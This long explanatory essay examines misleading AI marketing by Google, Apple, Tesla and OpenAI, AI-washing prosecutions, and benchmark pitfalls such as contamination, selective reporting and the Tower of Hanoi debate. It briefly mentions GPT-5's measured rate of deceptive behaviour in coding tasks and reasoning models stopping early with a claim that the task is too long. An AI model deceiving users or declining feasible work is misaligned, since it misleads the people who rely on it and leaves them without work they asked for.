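The worst false claims, about AI that barely existed, come mostly from small vendors. Google and OpenAI, which build frontier models, have been criticized for edited demonstrations and flattering comparisons. Apple and Tesla fall somewhere in between. Both are huge companies that advertised AI features before the features worked.

### Google's Gemini video

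Google introduced its Gemini models on 6 December 2023 with a video called "Hands-on with Gemini". In it, a person draws, handles objects and makes gestures while a voice comments immediately, as if the model were watching and listening. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, recommended the video as the best way to understand Gemini's "underlying amazing capabilities". Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged* quotes the small print under the video, where Google disclosed that it had reduced the delay before each answer and shortened the answers.

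The spoken conversation with Gemini in the video never took place. A Google spokesperson told Android Authority that the company made the video by "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text". In the video, the person silently makes the hand shapes for rock, paper, scissors, and the voice names the game. But in *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a company blog post from the same day, Gemini first gets a separate photograph of each hand. It takes the fist for someone knocking on a wooden door and the two extended fingers for the number two. It names the game after Google puts all three hands in one picture and adds a hint that they belong to a game.

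Google stood by the video. *Google VP Sissie Hsiao* (Robison, 2023) reports that Hsiao called it "completely real", though shortened in parts. Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's leaders, pointed to the blog post. They had a point, since Google had disclosed its method on the first day, and The Decoder (2023) agreed that Gemini had the underlying abilities. But leaving out a typed hint does more than shorten a video. The small print arguably made the video more misleading, because a viewer who read about two minor edits would naturally assume there were no major ones.

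The National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's self-regulator, later opened an inquiry into the video. According to BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024), Google agreed to hide the video from search results but leave it viewable alongside the blog post. The division did not rule on whether the video was misleading. The video overstated what Gemini could do in 2023, but it was a fair preview of a version Google released in 2025, which can talk about live camera footage.

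### Apple's missing Siri

At its developer conference in June 2024, Apple showed a new version of Siri, its voice assistant, that could use personal information on the user's phone. The iPhone 16 went on sale that September, and Apple advertised it with this version of Siri. In one advertisement, the actor Bella Ramsey asks Siri for the name of a man from a meeting at a café a couple of months earlier, but no iPhone on sale could handle such a request.

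Apple postponed the new Siri in March 2025 and withdrew the advertisements after they had run for several months, according to MacRumors' *Apple to Pay $250 Million to Settle Class Action Over Delayed Siri* (2026). Buyers sued that month on behalf of everyone who had bought a device capable of running Apple's AI features, according to Axios' *Apple sued for false advertising over Apple Intelligence* (2025). The National Advertising Division concluded that Apple had falsely suggested the new Siri was "available now", CTV News reports.

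In May 2026 Apple agreed to pay $250 million in a settlement over Siri, without admitting wrongdoing. Apple said the case concerned "the availability of two additional features" (Lake, 2026, *What is the Apple Siri settlement?*). Those features had still not been released, and AppleInsider (2026) expected them with iOS 27, the phone software that Apple was due to present in June. A judge will decide on final approval of the settlement after a hearing on 24 February 2027.

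The buyers' experts estimated that each customer overpaid by $61.06. Lake cites roughly 37 million eligible phones, which puts the total overpayment at about $2.3 billion. The settlement is about a ninth of that, before lawyers' fees. Working for the buyers may have raised the experts' estimate, and any settlement also allows for the chance that the buyers would have lost. But if the estimate is even close to right, Apple gained more from advertising an unfinished product than it will pay in the settlement. Shareholders led by South Korea's National Pension Service have brought a separate suit over the fall in Apple's share price. Apple denies that fraud caused the fall.

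### Tesla's "Full Self-Driving"

Tesla made two claims about its cars, one about what the software did and one about what the hardware would eventually allow.

From May 2021 Tesla's website described a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the cars could not drive themselves then and still couldn't in December 2025. The department adopted a judge's finding that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla had argued the department had known about the names since 2014 and 2016, which may show that the regulator was slow but doesn't show that the names were accurate.

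The judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars, but the California DMV gave Tesla time to change its marketing instead. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving". In February 2026, the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing and would keep its licences.

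In October 2016, Tesla began telling buyers that its new cars already had all the hardware they needed for full self-driving. Many customers then paid thousands of dollars for the software in advance. In April 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, acknowledged that millions of cars built between early 2019 and early 2023 could not drive unsupervised with the computers they had, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026). His reason, The Driven (2026) reports, was that the older computer, Hardware 3, has an eighth of its successor's memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data in and out of memory. In December, he went further and conceded that the computer had a hardware fault in about four million cars, according to Wietlisbach's *Musk gibt Chip-Defekt bei vier Millionen Teslas zu* (2026).

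Musk says Tesla once believed Hardware 3 would be enough. Even if that is true, Tesla had not finished the software, so it could not know what hardware the finished version would need. It presented a guess as a fact about the cars it was selling, and customers had no way to tell that it was a guess.

Californian buyers are suing over the hardware claim, which Tesla denies was misleading. In October 2026 an appeals court ruled that they could not sue as a group, because they could not show that all of them had seen the claim before buying. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that the court did not decide whether the claim was false. The buyers have since asked the full court to review the ruling, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*. The size of a payout is evidently a poor guide to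 how misleading the advertising was, since Apple withdrew its advertisements within months and is paying $250 million, while the Tesla case is still pending ten years after the first hardware claim.

Tesla has also dropped the name "Full Self-Driving" in Europe, where the product is now called "Tesla Assisted Driving". Germany had called the old name misleading (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). Tesla still uses it in the United States. The company has repeatedly set target dates for unsupervised driving in customers' cars. It now aims for the second quarter of 2027, and only in the areas where its robotaxis operate (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*).

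### OpenAI's percentile and its bar charts

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated version of the bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, with a score "around the top 10% of test takers". GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, comfortably above the pass mark. OpenAI's partners in the test included Casetext, a legal software company that was building a product on GPT-4.

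A percentile depends on whom the model is up against. Eric Martínez, then at MIT, traced the figure in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024) and found that it roughly matched results from the February sitting of the exam in Illinois. Many people who sit the exam in February are there because they failed in July, so they score worse than candidates in general. Martínez estimated where the same 298 points would put GPT-4 in other groups:

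| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th percentile | not estimated here |
| July candidates | just under 69th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

The last row is the relevant comparison for someone choosing between GPT-4 and a qualified lawyer. In that comparison, GPT-4 was near the bottom on essays, the part of the exam closest to a lawyer's written work. Martínez also questioned how the essays were graded, so even those figures may be too high. He did reproduce the multiple-choice score.

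So "top 10%" was defensible for one unrepresentative group but badly misleading as a description of test takers as a whole. Even after the correction, GPT-4's result was a large advance. OpenAI had put GPT-4's predecessor, GPT-3.5, around the bottom 10%, and a program that beats most first-time candidates would have astonished nearly everyone a few years earlier.

Two charts at the launch of GPT-5, on 7 August 2025, were misleading in a different way, because their bars did not match their labels. One showed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix real bugs in software. GPT-5 without extended reasoning scored 52.8% and an older model, o3, scored 69.1%, but GPT-5's bar was taller. The bar for o3 was the same height as the one for GPT-4o, which had scored 30.8%. The other chart compared how often models behaved deceptively in coding tasks. It listed GPT-5's rate as 50.0%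 and o3's as 47.4%, but GPT-5's bar was much shorter.

Sam Altman called it a "mega chart screwup" and directed people to the correct charts on OpenAI's website, which gave GPT-5's deception rate as 16.5%. The first mistake made GPT-5 look better than it was, but the second tripled its deception rate. Carelessness is the better explanation, since a company trying to deceive would hardly have made the second mistake. The carelessness was embarrassing at the launch of OpenAI's most important product of the year, but anyone who read the numbers could see that the bars were wrong. The bar exam figure was harder to check because doing so required data that OpenAI had not shown its audience.

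Other developers have also presented results misleadingly. In 2025, Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 model in a public ranking. An OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had found existing solutions in the literature.

### AI washing

In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought its first cases over AI washing, or exaggerated claims about using AI. Delphia, an investment adviser, had told clients that it used their data in machine-learning models to choose investments. According to the SEC, it had no such capability. The other case concerned Global Predictions' claim to be the first regulated AI financial adviser. The two firms paid a total of $400,000 without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

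The most complete alleged case of a company lacking the AI it advertised is Nate, a shopping app whose founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million. Saniger told investors that Nate's AI could complete a purchase on any shopping site without human help. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged him with fraud, alleging that Nate's automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre typed in the orders. Several companies now sell agents that can shop on a website, so what Saniger described was possible.

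The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection, announced five cases in September 2024 under the name Operation AI Comply. Three concerned schemes that promised customers an income from online shops, supposedly with AI's help. Get-rich-quick schemes like these existed long before AI. The FTC alleged that one of them, Ascend, had defrauded people of at least $25 million. A fourth case, against DoNotPay, concerned a service advertised as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay settled for $193,000 without admitting liability.

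The fifth case, against Rytr, doesn't fit the label of AI washing. The FTC objected that the writing tool Rytr sold could produce detailed fake product reviews, not that the company had exaggerated what the tool could do. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC set aside its order.

Workado advertised its program for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In an April 2025 case against the company, the FTC cited independent testing that found the program was 53% accurate on general text, barely better than chance.

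Investors and consumers have good reason to worry about firms like these, but their frauds are weak evidence about the companies that build frontier models. Nate's use of a call centre, for example, is not evidence that people secretly write GPT-5's responses. The larger companies' exaggerations are also harder to prosecute, because their products are real and the dispute is over how well they work or when they will work as promised.

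### Words with two meanings

A company can also mislead people without making a false statement. The Californian judge in the Tesla case found that the company's choice of names followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", according to Electrek.

LaCroix and colleagues describe "glosslighting", which works in a similar way but need not be deliberate. They find it in much of AI's technical vocabulary, not only in "reasoning".

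"Agent" is one of their main examples. They say that an agent, in everyday and philosophical use, has goals, deliberates and can sometimes deserve blame. The agents that companies sell are language models running software tools in a loop. Google describes its agents as having "reasoning, planning, and memory" and a degree of autonomy, which a reader could easily take to mean something like a colleague.

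The word "understanding" has caused trouble for much longer. In the 1970s the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that his colleagues would name a piece of code UNDERSTAND and so assume what they needed to prove. LaCroix and colleagues revive his remedy, which was to name the code something like G0034 and see whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it understood. The exercise is also useful for readers of press releases, who can cross out the verb in a claim that a model "understands video" and ask what the model got right, on which videos, and how often.

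The obvious reply is that every technical field borrows ordinary words. Physicists, for example, don't count holding a heavy box still as "work", and nobody considers that deceptive. LaCroix and colleagues accept much of this. They acknowledge that sciences normally start with everyday words and make their meanings more precise, and that "agent" has a long and respectable history in robotics and decision theory. They also credit the borrowed word "reward" with helping ideas move from psychology to computing and then to neuroscience, where it helped explain what dopamine cells do.

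LaCroix and colleagues answer that the audience has changed. Until the 1990s, mostly experts heard this language, and they knew its limits, but now investors, legislators and customers hear it too. They give the example of "fitness", a word biologists borrowed from ordinary speech and social Darwinists then put to terrible use. They consider it "wilful disregard" to keep using a word that will predictably mislead the public, and they don't think a footnote or scare quotes are enough to excuse it.

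How much a misleading name matters depends on what people stand to lose by misunderstanding it. A driver who takes "Full Self-Driving" literally may stop watching the road. "Agent" is a weaker case. People use a travel agent to get a trip booked, and a program that reliably books it meets that need, whether or not it deliberates. If it books the wrong flight, the problem is poor reliability, which a more modest name would not fix.

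The argument also needs evidence about what listeners believe, but LaCroix and colleagues rely mainly on examples. They cite research in which people who knew less about AI were more receptive to it. This finding fits their view but doesn't show that the vocabulary made people more receptive.

### How common is exaggeration?

These cases prove that AI companies, including some of the largest, exaggerate, and they show how it happens. They don't show how often, because nobody has counted the accurate claims, which don't lead to lawsuits or news stories. Twenty misleading claims out of forty would be a much bigger scandal than twenty out of four thousand.

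The way cases come to light also skews the list. Reporters examine a Google launch far more closely than a start-up's website, which makes large companies look worse. On the other hand, a small firm's claim of 98% accuracy is easy to test, while outsiders have no access to an unreleased model or to demonstrations that a company recorded and threw away. It is hard to say which effect is stronger.

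In 2019 MMC Ventures, a London investment firm, examined 2,830 European start-ups that had been labelled as AI companies. In about 40% of them, it found no evidence that AI played a material part in the product. Outsiders, such as websites that sort companies by industry, had often applied the label, so the figure doesn't show that 40% of the start-ups were lying. The figure also predates ChatGPT. Start-ups that wanted AI then usually had to build their own, but they can now rent a frontier model in an afternoon, so the share with no AI at all has probably fallen. It would now be more useful to measure how far products fall short of their advertising.

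There seems to be no comparable figure for frontier developers. Researchers could produce one with existing methods by collecting every factual claim in the companies' launch announcements over a year, deciding in advance what counts as misleading, and having outsiders test a random sample. They would need to test critics' claims the same way to find out whether the companies are any worse than their critics.

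## How do tests overstate or understate what AI can do?

Most claims about what a model can do today rest on a benchmark score. Even an honestly reported, correctly calculated score can overstate or understate the model's ability.

### Knowing the test in advance

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model may recall an answer instead of working it out, which would make its score poor evidence of how it handles new questions. This is hard to avoid because developers train on much of the public web, where researchers publish their benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark in OpenAI's botched GPT-5 chart, consists of 500 real bug fixes from twelve popular Python projects, and anyone can read the fixes online. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, warns that the scores may therefore not carry over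 to private code.

Researchers also leak test questions. Balloccu and colleagues (2024) audited 255 studies of ChatGPT and found that academics had exposed about 4.7 million test items to the models within a year, according to *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026).

A company can also raise a score without seeing any of the questions, by training on material that resembles them. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, tested this with data from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a website that rates models by having people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. They trained a model on a fixed amount of data and varied how much of it came from LMArena. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% with no LMArena data to 49.9% with 70%, but the model improved little at other tasks.

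LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by an AI, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect on the live ranking. But the experiment still shows that practice for one kind of test can double a score without making the model much better at anything else.

### Picking the best of many tries

Singh and colleagues complained mainly about private testing. LMArena let companies enter several unreleased versions of a model anonymously, see how each did, and publish only the one they preferred. Meta had 27 versions on the site in the month before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

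Reporting only the best score from several versions of a model inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a company tests ten versions on 200 questions each, and each version would answer 60% correctly in the long run. Luck typically moves a score by about 3.5 points either way (the standard error, √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200)). The highest of the ten scores will be 1.54 standard errors above 60% on average, so the company can truthfully report about 65%. On new questions, the version with that score would average 60%.

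That calculation treats each version's luck as independent. In practice the versions are siblings that find the same questions hard, so they tend to be lucky or unlucky together. If the correlation between their scores is ρ, the expected gain shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). The average best score is then:

| Versions tried | ρ = 0 (independent) | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 (near-identical) |
|---|---|---|---|
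| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 62.0% | 61.4% | 60.6% |
| 10 | 65.3% | 63.8% | 61.7% |
| 27 | 66.9% | 64.9% | 62.2% |

Outsiders usually don't know how many versions of a model a developer tried or how similar they were. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) therefore estimates how many hidden tries a published lead could survive. In their examples, 27 related versions call for as much extra caution as 5 to 19 independent ones. Yang and Chen also checked 394 pairs of neighbouring models on another ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of them, the higher model's lead was too small to distinguish from chance even with no hidden tries, so readers lose almost nothing by ignoring one-place differences in such rankings.

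LMArena and its critics disagree about how much private testing distorts its results. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlap. They do, which is why a company that tests many versions can gain a few places by keeping one that scored well by luck. LMArena has a stronger case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another, which are hard to reconcile. LMArena says they chose the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily. It puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to vanish as new votes come in. A live site does have that advantage over a fixed test, whose questions never change.

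Both sides have a stake in this dispute, since several of the critics worked for Cohere, which enters its models on LMArena, and LMArena was defending its own product. LMArena did agree to mark scores as provisional after release if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel.

Meta also advertised an LMArena result for Llama 4 that came from a version it had tuned to please human voters. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes that version's answers as longer, more heavily formatted and fond of emoticons. The tuned version ranked second, or fifth once LMArena adjusted for style, while the standard version that people could download ranked 32nd. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a customised model.

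Meta's defence was weak. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not forbid customised versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the name, but readers were not told that the result did not apply to the model on offer. Meta denied training on test questions. Yann LeCun, its departing chief AI scientist, later admitted that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

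The 32nd place probably understated the standard model's ability, because LMArena measures what voters like. The model ranked 15th of 101 at its release on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that combines many benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*. So Meta had presented a respectable model as the second best in the world.

### Who owns the questions

In November 2024 Epoch introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. The best models could solve about 2%. The next month OpenAI announced that its unreleased model o3 had solved more than 25%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, which became public only after the o3 announcement.

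OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 of the FrontierMath problems. It could see the questions and solutions for all but 50, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that the people who wrote the problems had not known this. Branford and Kraft (2026) say in *The Benchmark Trap* that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. They conclude that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation".

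When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and got about 10%, not the 25% OpenAI had announced, as Gülen (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*. Differences between the tests could explain the gap, though it looked like proof of cheating. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised* quotes OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, as saying at the announcement that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that o3 had used a great deal of computing on each problem. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested an early o3, said that the public one was a different model and that every released setting used less computing. Epoch's set of problems had also changed, from 180 to 290, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*.

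The original 25% was therefore probably a real result, from a system that was not for sale. If OpenAI had trained o3 on the solutions, the released model would probably have reproduced more than 10% of them.

The arrangement was still a bad one. A company that holds the solutions can use them to choose between versions of a model, which inflates the score without any training on the test. Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* concedes that OpenAI's exclusive access "diminished confidence" in the FrontierMath results of OpenAI's models, and promises that Epoch will keep ownership of future benchmarks. But Branford and Kraft go too far, because outsiders found both the funding and the lower score within months, and Epoch published the lower score even though its funder had made the model.

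### Tests with misleading names

A test with no leaks and no selection can still measure something other than what its name suggests. Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. According to Branford and Kraft's summary, more than half relied on a contested definition of the quality they were meant to measure, or gave no definition, and nearly half came with no argument or evidence that they measured it. Branford and Kraft infer that many benchmarks are "largely useless". That doesn't follow, because a test can track a useful skill even if its makers haven't shown that it does. To find out whether it does, someone has to compare its scores with how well models perform on the real task.

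METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares automatic test results with maintainers' judgments of AI-written code. SWE-bench Verified counts a bug as fixed if the model's change passes a set of automatic tests. In real projects, a maintainer reads the change and decides whether to accept it. METR hired four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written changes. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one. To measure how strict they were, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers accepted 68% of those.

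METR adjusted for the maintainers' fussiness and still found that they would reject about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than in their official results. Some of the rejected changes were merely untidy, while others broke different parts of the program or did not fix the bug.

A manager who read a score of 60% as "it will fix 60% of our bugs" would therefore have expected far too much. But METR says it has not found a fundamental limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers normally revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025, is several generations old. METR also saw hints that the gap was widening over time, but they largely disappear if you count only models that were the best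 available at the time.

### The ceiling and the floor

The scores so far are averages over single tries. For many jobs, it matters more whether a model can do a task at all, or whether it does it every time. A model's ceiling is what it gets right at least once in several tries, and its floor is what it gets right on every try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures both, using questions that people find easy.

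Kelly and colleagues gave each model six tries at each question. A model that gets five of the six right has a single-try score of 5/6, or 83%. Its ceiling is the chance that at least one of four tries is right, which is 100% because only one of the six was wrong. Its floor is the chance that all four are right, which is 5/15, or 33%, because only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four tries leave out the wrong answer. The questions came in groups of four that differed slightly in wording or picture. The strictest measure is the probability that a model gets all four questions in a group right on four tries each, which requires sixteen correct answers out of sixteen.

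One of the 544 questions shows coffee mugs and asks how many in front have no steam rising. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged only 86% on the strict measure. The gaps between models were also wider on the strict measure, where Claude Opus 5.5 trailed the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 29.4 points, compared with 6.6 points on single tries.

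GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on single tries. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have scored about 70% on the strict measure (0.978 to the sixteenth power). It scored 92.4% because it got a few questions wrong nearly every time and the rest right nearly every time. Users can learn to avoid such consistent failures, so they are less dangerous than intermittent ones, which account for about half of the shortfall across the 18 models.

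About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of vision, such as miscounting objects. Longer reasoning hardly helped with these, although it helped a lot with text. In another 8%, the model answered the familiar version of a question or accepted a false premise. ChatGPT made the same mistake with the altered Monty Hall puzzles, so the weakness has persisted through several generations of models. But it has become rare. These errors made up less than 1% of all answers, even though Kelly and colleagues chose the questions because models got them wrong.

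The main caveat is that Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model from an earlier panel had failed it, so the results overstate how often models fail at easy questions in general. People given one try and no tools got 91% of the benchmark's original questions right, which is worse than the best models. Nobody asked them for sixteen right answers in a row, and a person who slipped at random 9% of the time would manage that only about once in five attempts. The benchmark shows that a model which passes a demonstration may well fail an almost identical task the next day, but it doesn't show that people are more reliable than the best models.

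Newton complained in 2024 that critics focus on the floor of AI's abilities while the builders raise the ceiling. Whether a model's best or worst performance matters more depends on the job. Someone who wants a proof needs the model to succeed only once, because a computer can check the results and discard the failures. A company that wants a model to pay invoices unsupervised needs even its worst performance to be good enough.

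### Scores that come out too low

Tests can understate what a model can do when a wrong answer key marks its correct answers as mistakes. Humanity's Last Exam is a much harder benchmark of expert questions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 of its physics questions, which found that 16 of the official answers were incorrect or physically impossible. A physicist who answered all 99 correctly would score only about 84%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a similar fault in coding benchmarks, where tests written to check one particular fix can reject a different fix that works just as well. OpenAI has an obvious interest in making this claim, but the fault is a natural result of reusing tests that programmers wrote for another purpose. METR looked for this problem in SWE-bench Verified and found it in only 1 of the 27 bugs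 it checked.

Trivial choices about marking can also change scores. The testing firm Artificial Analysis first gave the smaller Llama 4 model 36 points on its index. The score rose to 43 after the firm began accepting multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A", The Decoder reported.

The largest effects come from elicitation, meaning the settings, tools and prompts a tester uses to draw out what a model can do. In Kelly and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8% on the strict measure with its reasoning switched off and 45% with it turned up. Both figures are accurate, but a paper that reported the 8% without mentioning the setting would badly mislead readers about what the model can do.

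Papers of that kind are common. Gringras and Salahshoor searched for academic papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned language models. Of the 112,303 they found, 18,574 tested a named model on work in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. Among the papers on models that can reason, only 21% of those with readable full text disclosed whether reasoning was on, and only 2% did so in the abstract, the part most people read.

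The models were also old. Gringras and Salahshoor measured how far the best model tested in each paper was behind the best one available at the time of the test. The median gap was 10.45 ECI points. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months apart in 2025, are about 8 points apart. The gap grew by 4.07 points a year. In early 2026, the best model a paper tested was most often GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. Yet an estimated 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general. A doctor could read in 2026 that "AI" can't diagnose some disease, when the evidence came from a cheap model released two years earlier and tested with its reasoning switched off.

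The gap's size is much less certain than its existence. Only 18% of the papers with readable full text give the date of the test, so for nearly all the rest Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that it was 180 days before publication. Their headline median is 10.45 points, but other assumptions give medians from 3.8 to 14.8. For the 746 papers that state a date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median gap was 3.52 points. Researchers who state a date may be more careful than most, or 180 days may be too short a guess. Either way, anyone who quotes the 10.45 figure should also quote the 3.52.

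Gringras and Salahshoor also warn that a finding isn't necessarily wrong because it came from an outdated model. A failure in an old model may persist in a new one, as the trouble with altered puzzles did, and only rerunning the test can show whether it does. They suspected that papers with negative conclusions would use more outdated models than papers with positive ones, but found no such difference. So there is no sign here that critics pick weak models on purpose.

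In practice, the lag between testing a model and publishing the results still favours the critics, because a finding that a model can't do a task may be out of date before the paper appears. Newer models can usually still do what older ones could, so findings of success are more likely to hold.

### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and four colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which set off a heated argument by reporting a low score for "reasoning" models. These models write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. The researchers distrusted the usual mathematics benchmarks, partly because of contamination, so they used puzzles whose difficulty they could raise gradually.

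The best known of these puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks this takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten. In another puzzle, River Crossing, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The models had to write out every move without using tools, and a program checked each move.

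Reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones on the easiest puzzles but pulled ahead at medium difficulty. Beyond a certain puzzle size, the accuracy of both kinds fell to roughly zero, and in the Tower of Hanoi the reasoning models had reached that point by about ten disks. Two other results seemed stranger: the reasoning models began to write less reasoning as they neared that point, although they had room for more, and giving them the correct procedure in advance barely helped. Marcus asked in a headline whether the findings were a knockout blow for language models.

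A rebuttal appeared within days from Alex Lawsen, who listed the model Claude Opus as his co-author. It made three objections:

1. The models had a limit on how much they could write, and the full list of moves for a large tower would not fit.
2. Some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Apple used a boat for three people with six or more pairs, and it has long been known that six pairs can't cross in such a boat. The models scored zero for failing to do the impossible.
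3. When Lawsen asked models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, they wrote one that worked.

Lawsen later said he had written the paper as a joke and that it contained mistakes. The second objection is still correct, and embarrassing for Apple. But it doesn't fully explain the models' failures, because they also failed the puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

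The first objection, about the limit on tokens (words or parts of words), explains less than it seems to. At about ten tokens a move, ten disks need roughly 10,000 tokens, or 20,000 if the model writes every move in both its reasoning and its answer. Apple allowed 64,000, so the limit would not have mattered until about twelve disks, and the models had failed before that. They did sometimes stop early and write that the full list would be too long, which is closer to refusing the task than to being unable to do it.

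A small, constant error rate could also produce much of the collapse. Suppose a model makes each move correctly with probability 99.9%, however tall the tower is. It will finish a seven-disk tower 88% of the time, a ten-disk tower 36% and a twelve-disk tower 2%. The graph would look as if the model's reasoning had broken down at some critical size, even though its skill at each move never changed. This doesn't explain everything Apple saw, in particular the shrinking amount of reasoning, but it is a good reason not to infer a breakdown in reasoning from a steep curve.

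In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated both puzzles and gave each side something. They let models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that the output limit no longer applied, and the models still stumbled at around eight disks. In River Crossing, once every puzzle had a solution, models managed more than 100 pairs. (Those puzzles must have had a boat for at least four, which makes any number of pairs possible.)

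The third objection was about what counts as the model. Marcus counted the program as a win for hybrid systems. Apple had asked whether a language model could carry out a long procedure by itself, and in early 2025 it couldn't. A customer would ask whether the model can get the puzzle solved, and would let it write the program. Both questions are reasonable, but the models' failure on Apple's is weak support for a title that calls their thinking an illusion, since most people couldn't write out 1,023 moves without a mistake either.

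Later systems got much further. In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had a small, cheap model solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave it the strategy, asked for one move at a time and chose each move by a vote among several attempts. The experiment shows that errors in a long procedure need not accumulate if they are caught along the way, but it didn't test whether the model could have discovered the strategy.

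The strongest models of late 2026 also make fewer mistakes without such help. On the mathematical and rule-following questions in Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98% on the strict measure. Kelly and colleagues counted 132 cases of a model making an error in a simple text procedure, and 111 of them came from the smallest models. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the right result step by step and then wrote down a different answer. But most people finish one of these questions in a minute or two, so the questions are a much easier test than a thousand moves in a row.

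## How fast is AI improving when outsiders measure it?

Most benchmarks are useful too briefly to show a long trend. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that a very bad model and an even worse one both score 0% on a hard test, so the test can't distinguish them. A few years later, every new model gets nearly everything right, and the test is useless again. In March 2025, METR introduced the best-known way around this, which is to measure a task by how long a person needs to do it. That scale can run from seconds to weeks.

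### Measuring tasks in human hours

METR calls its measure the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure, which has four steps:

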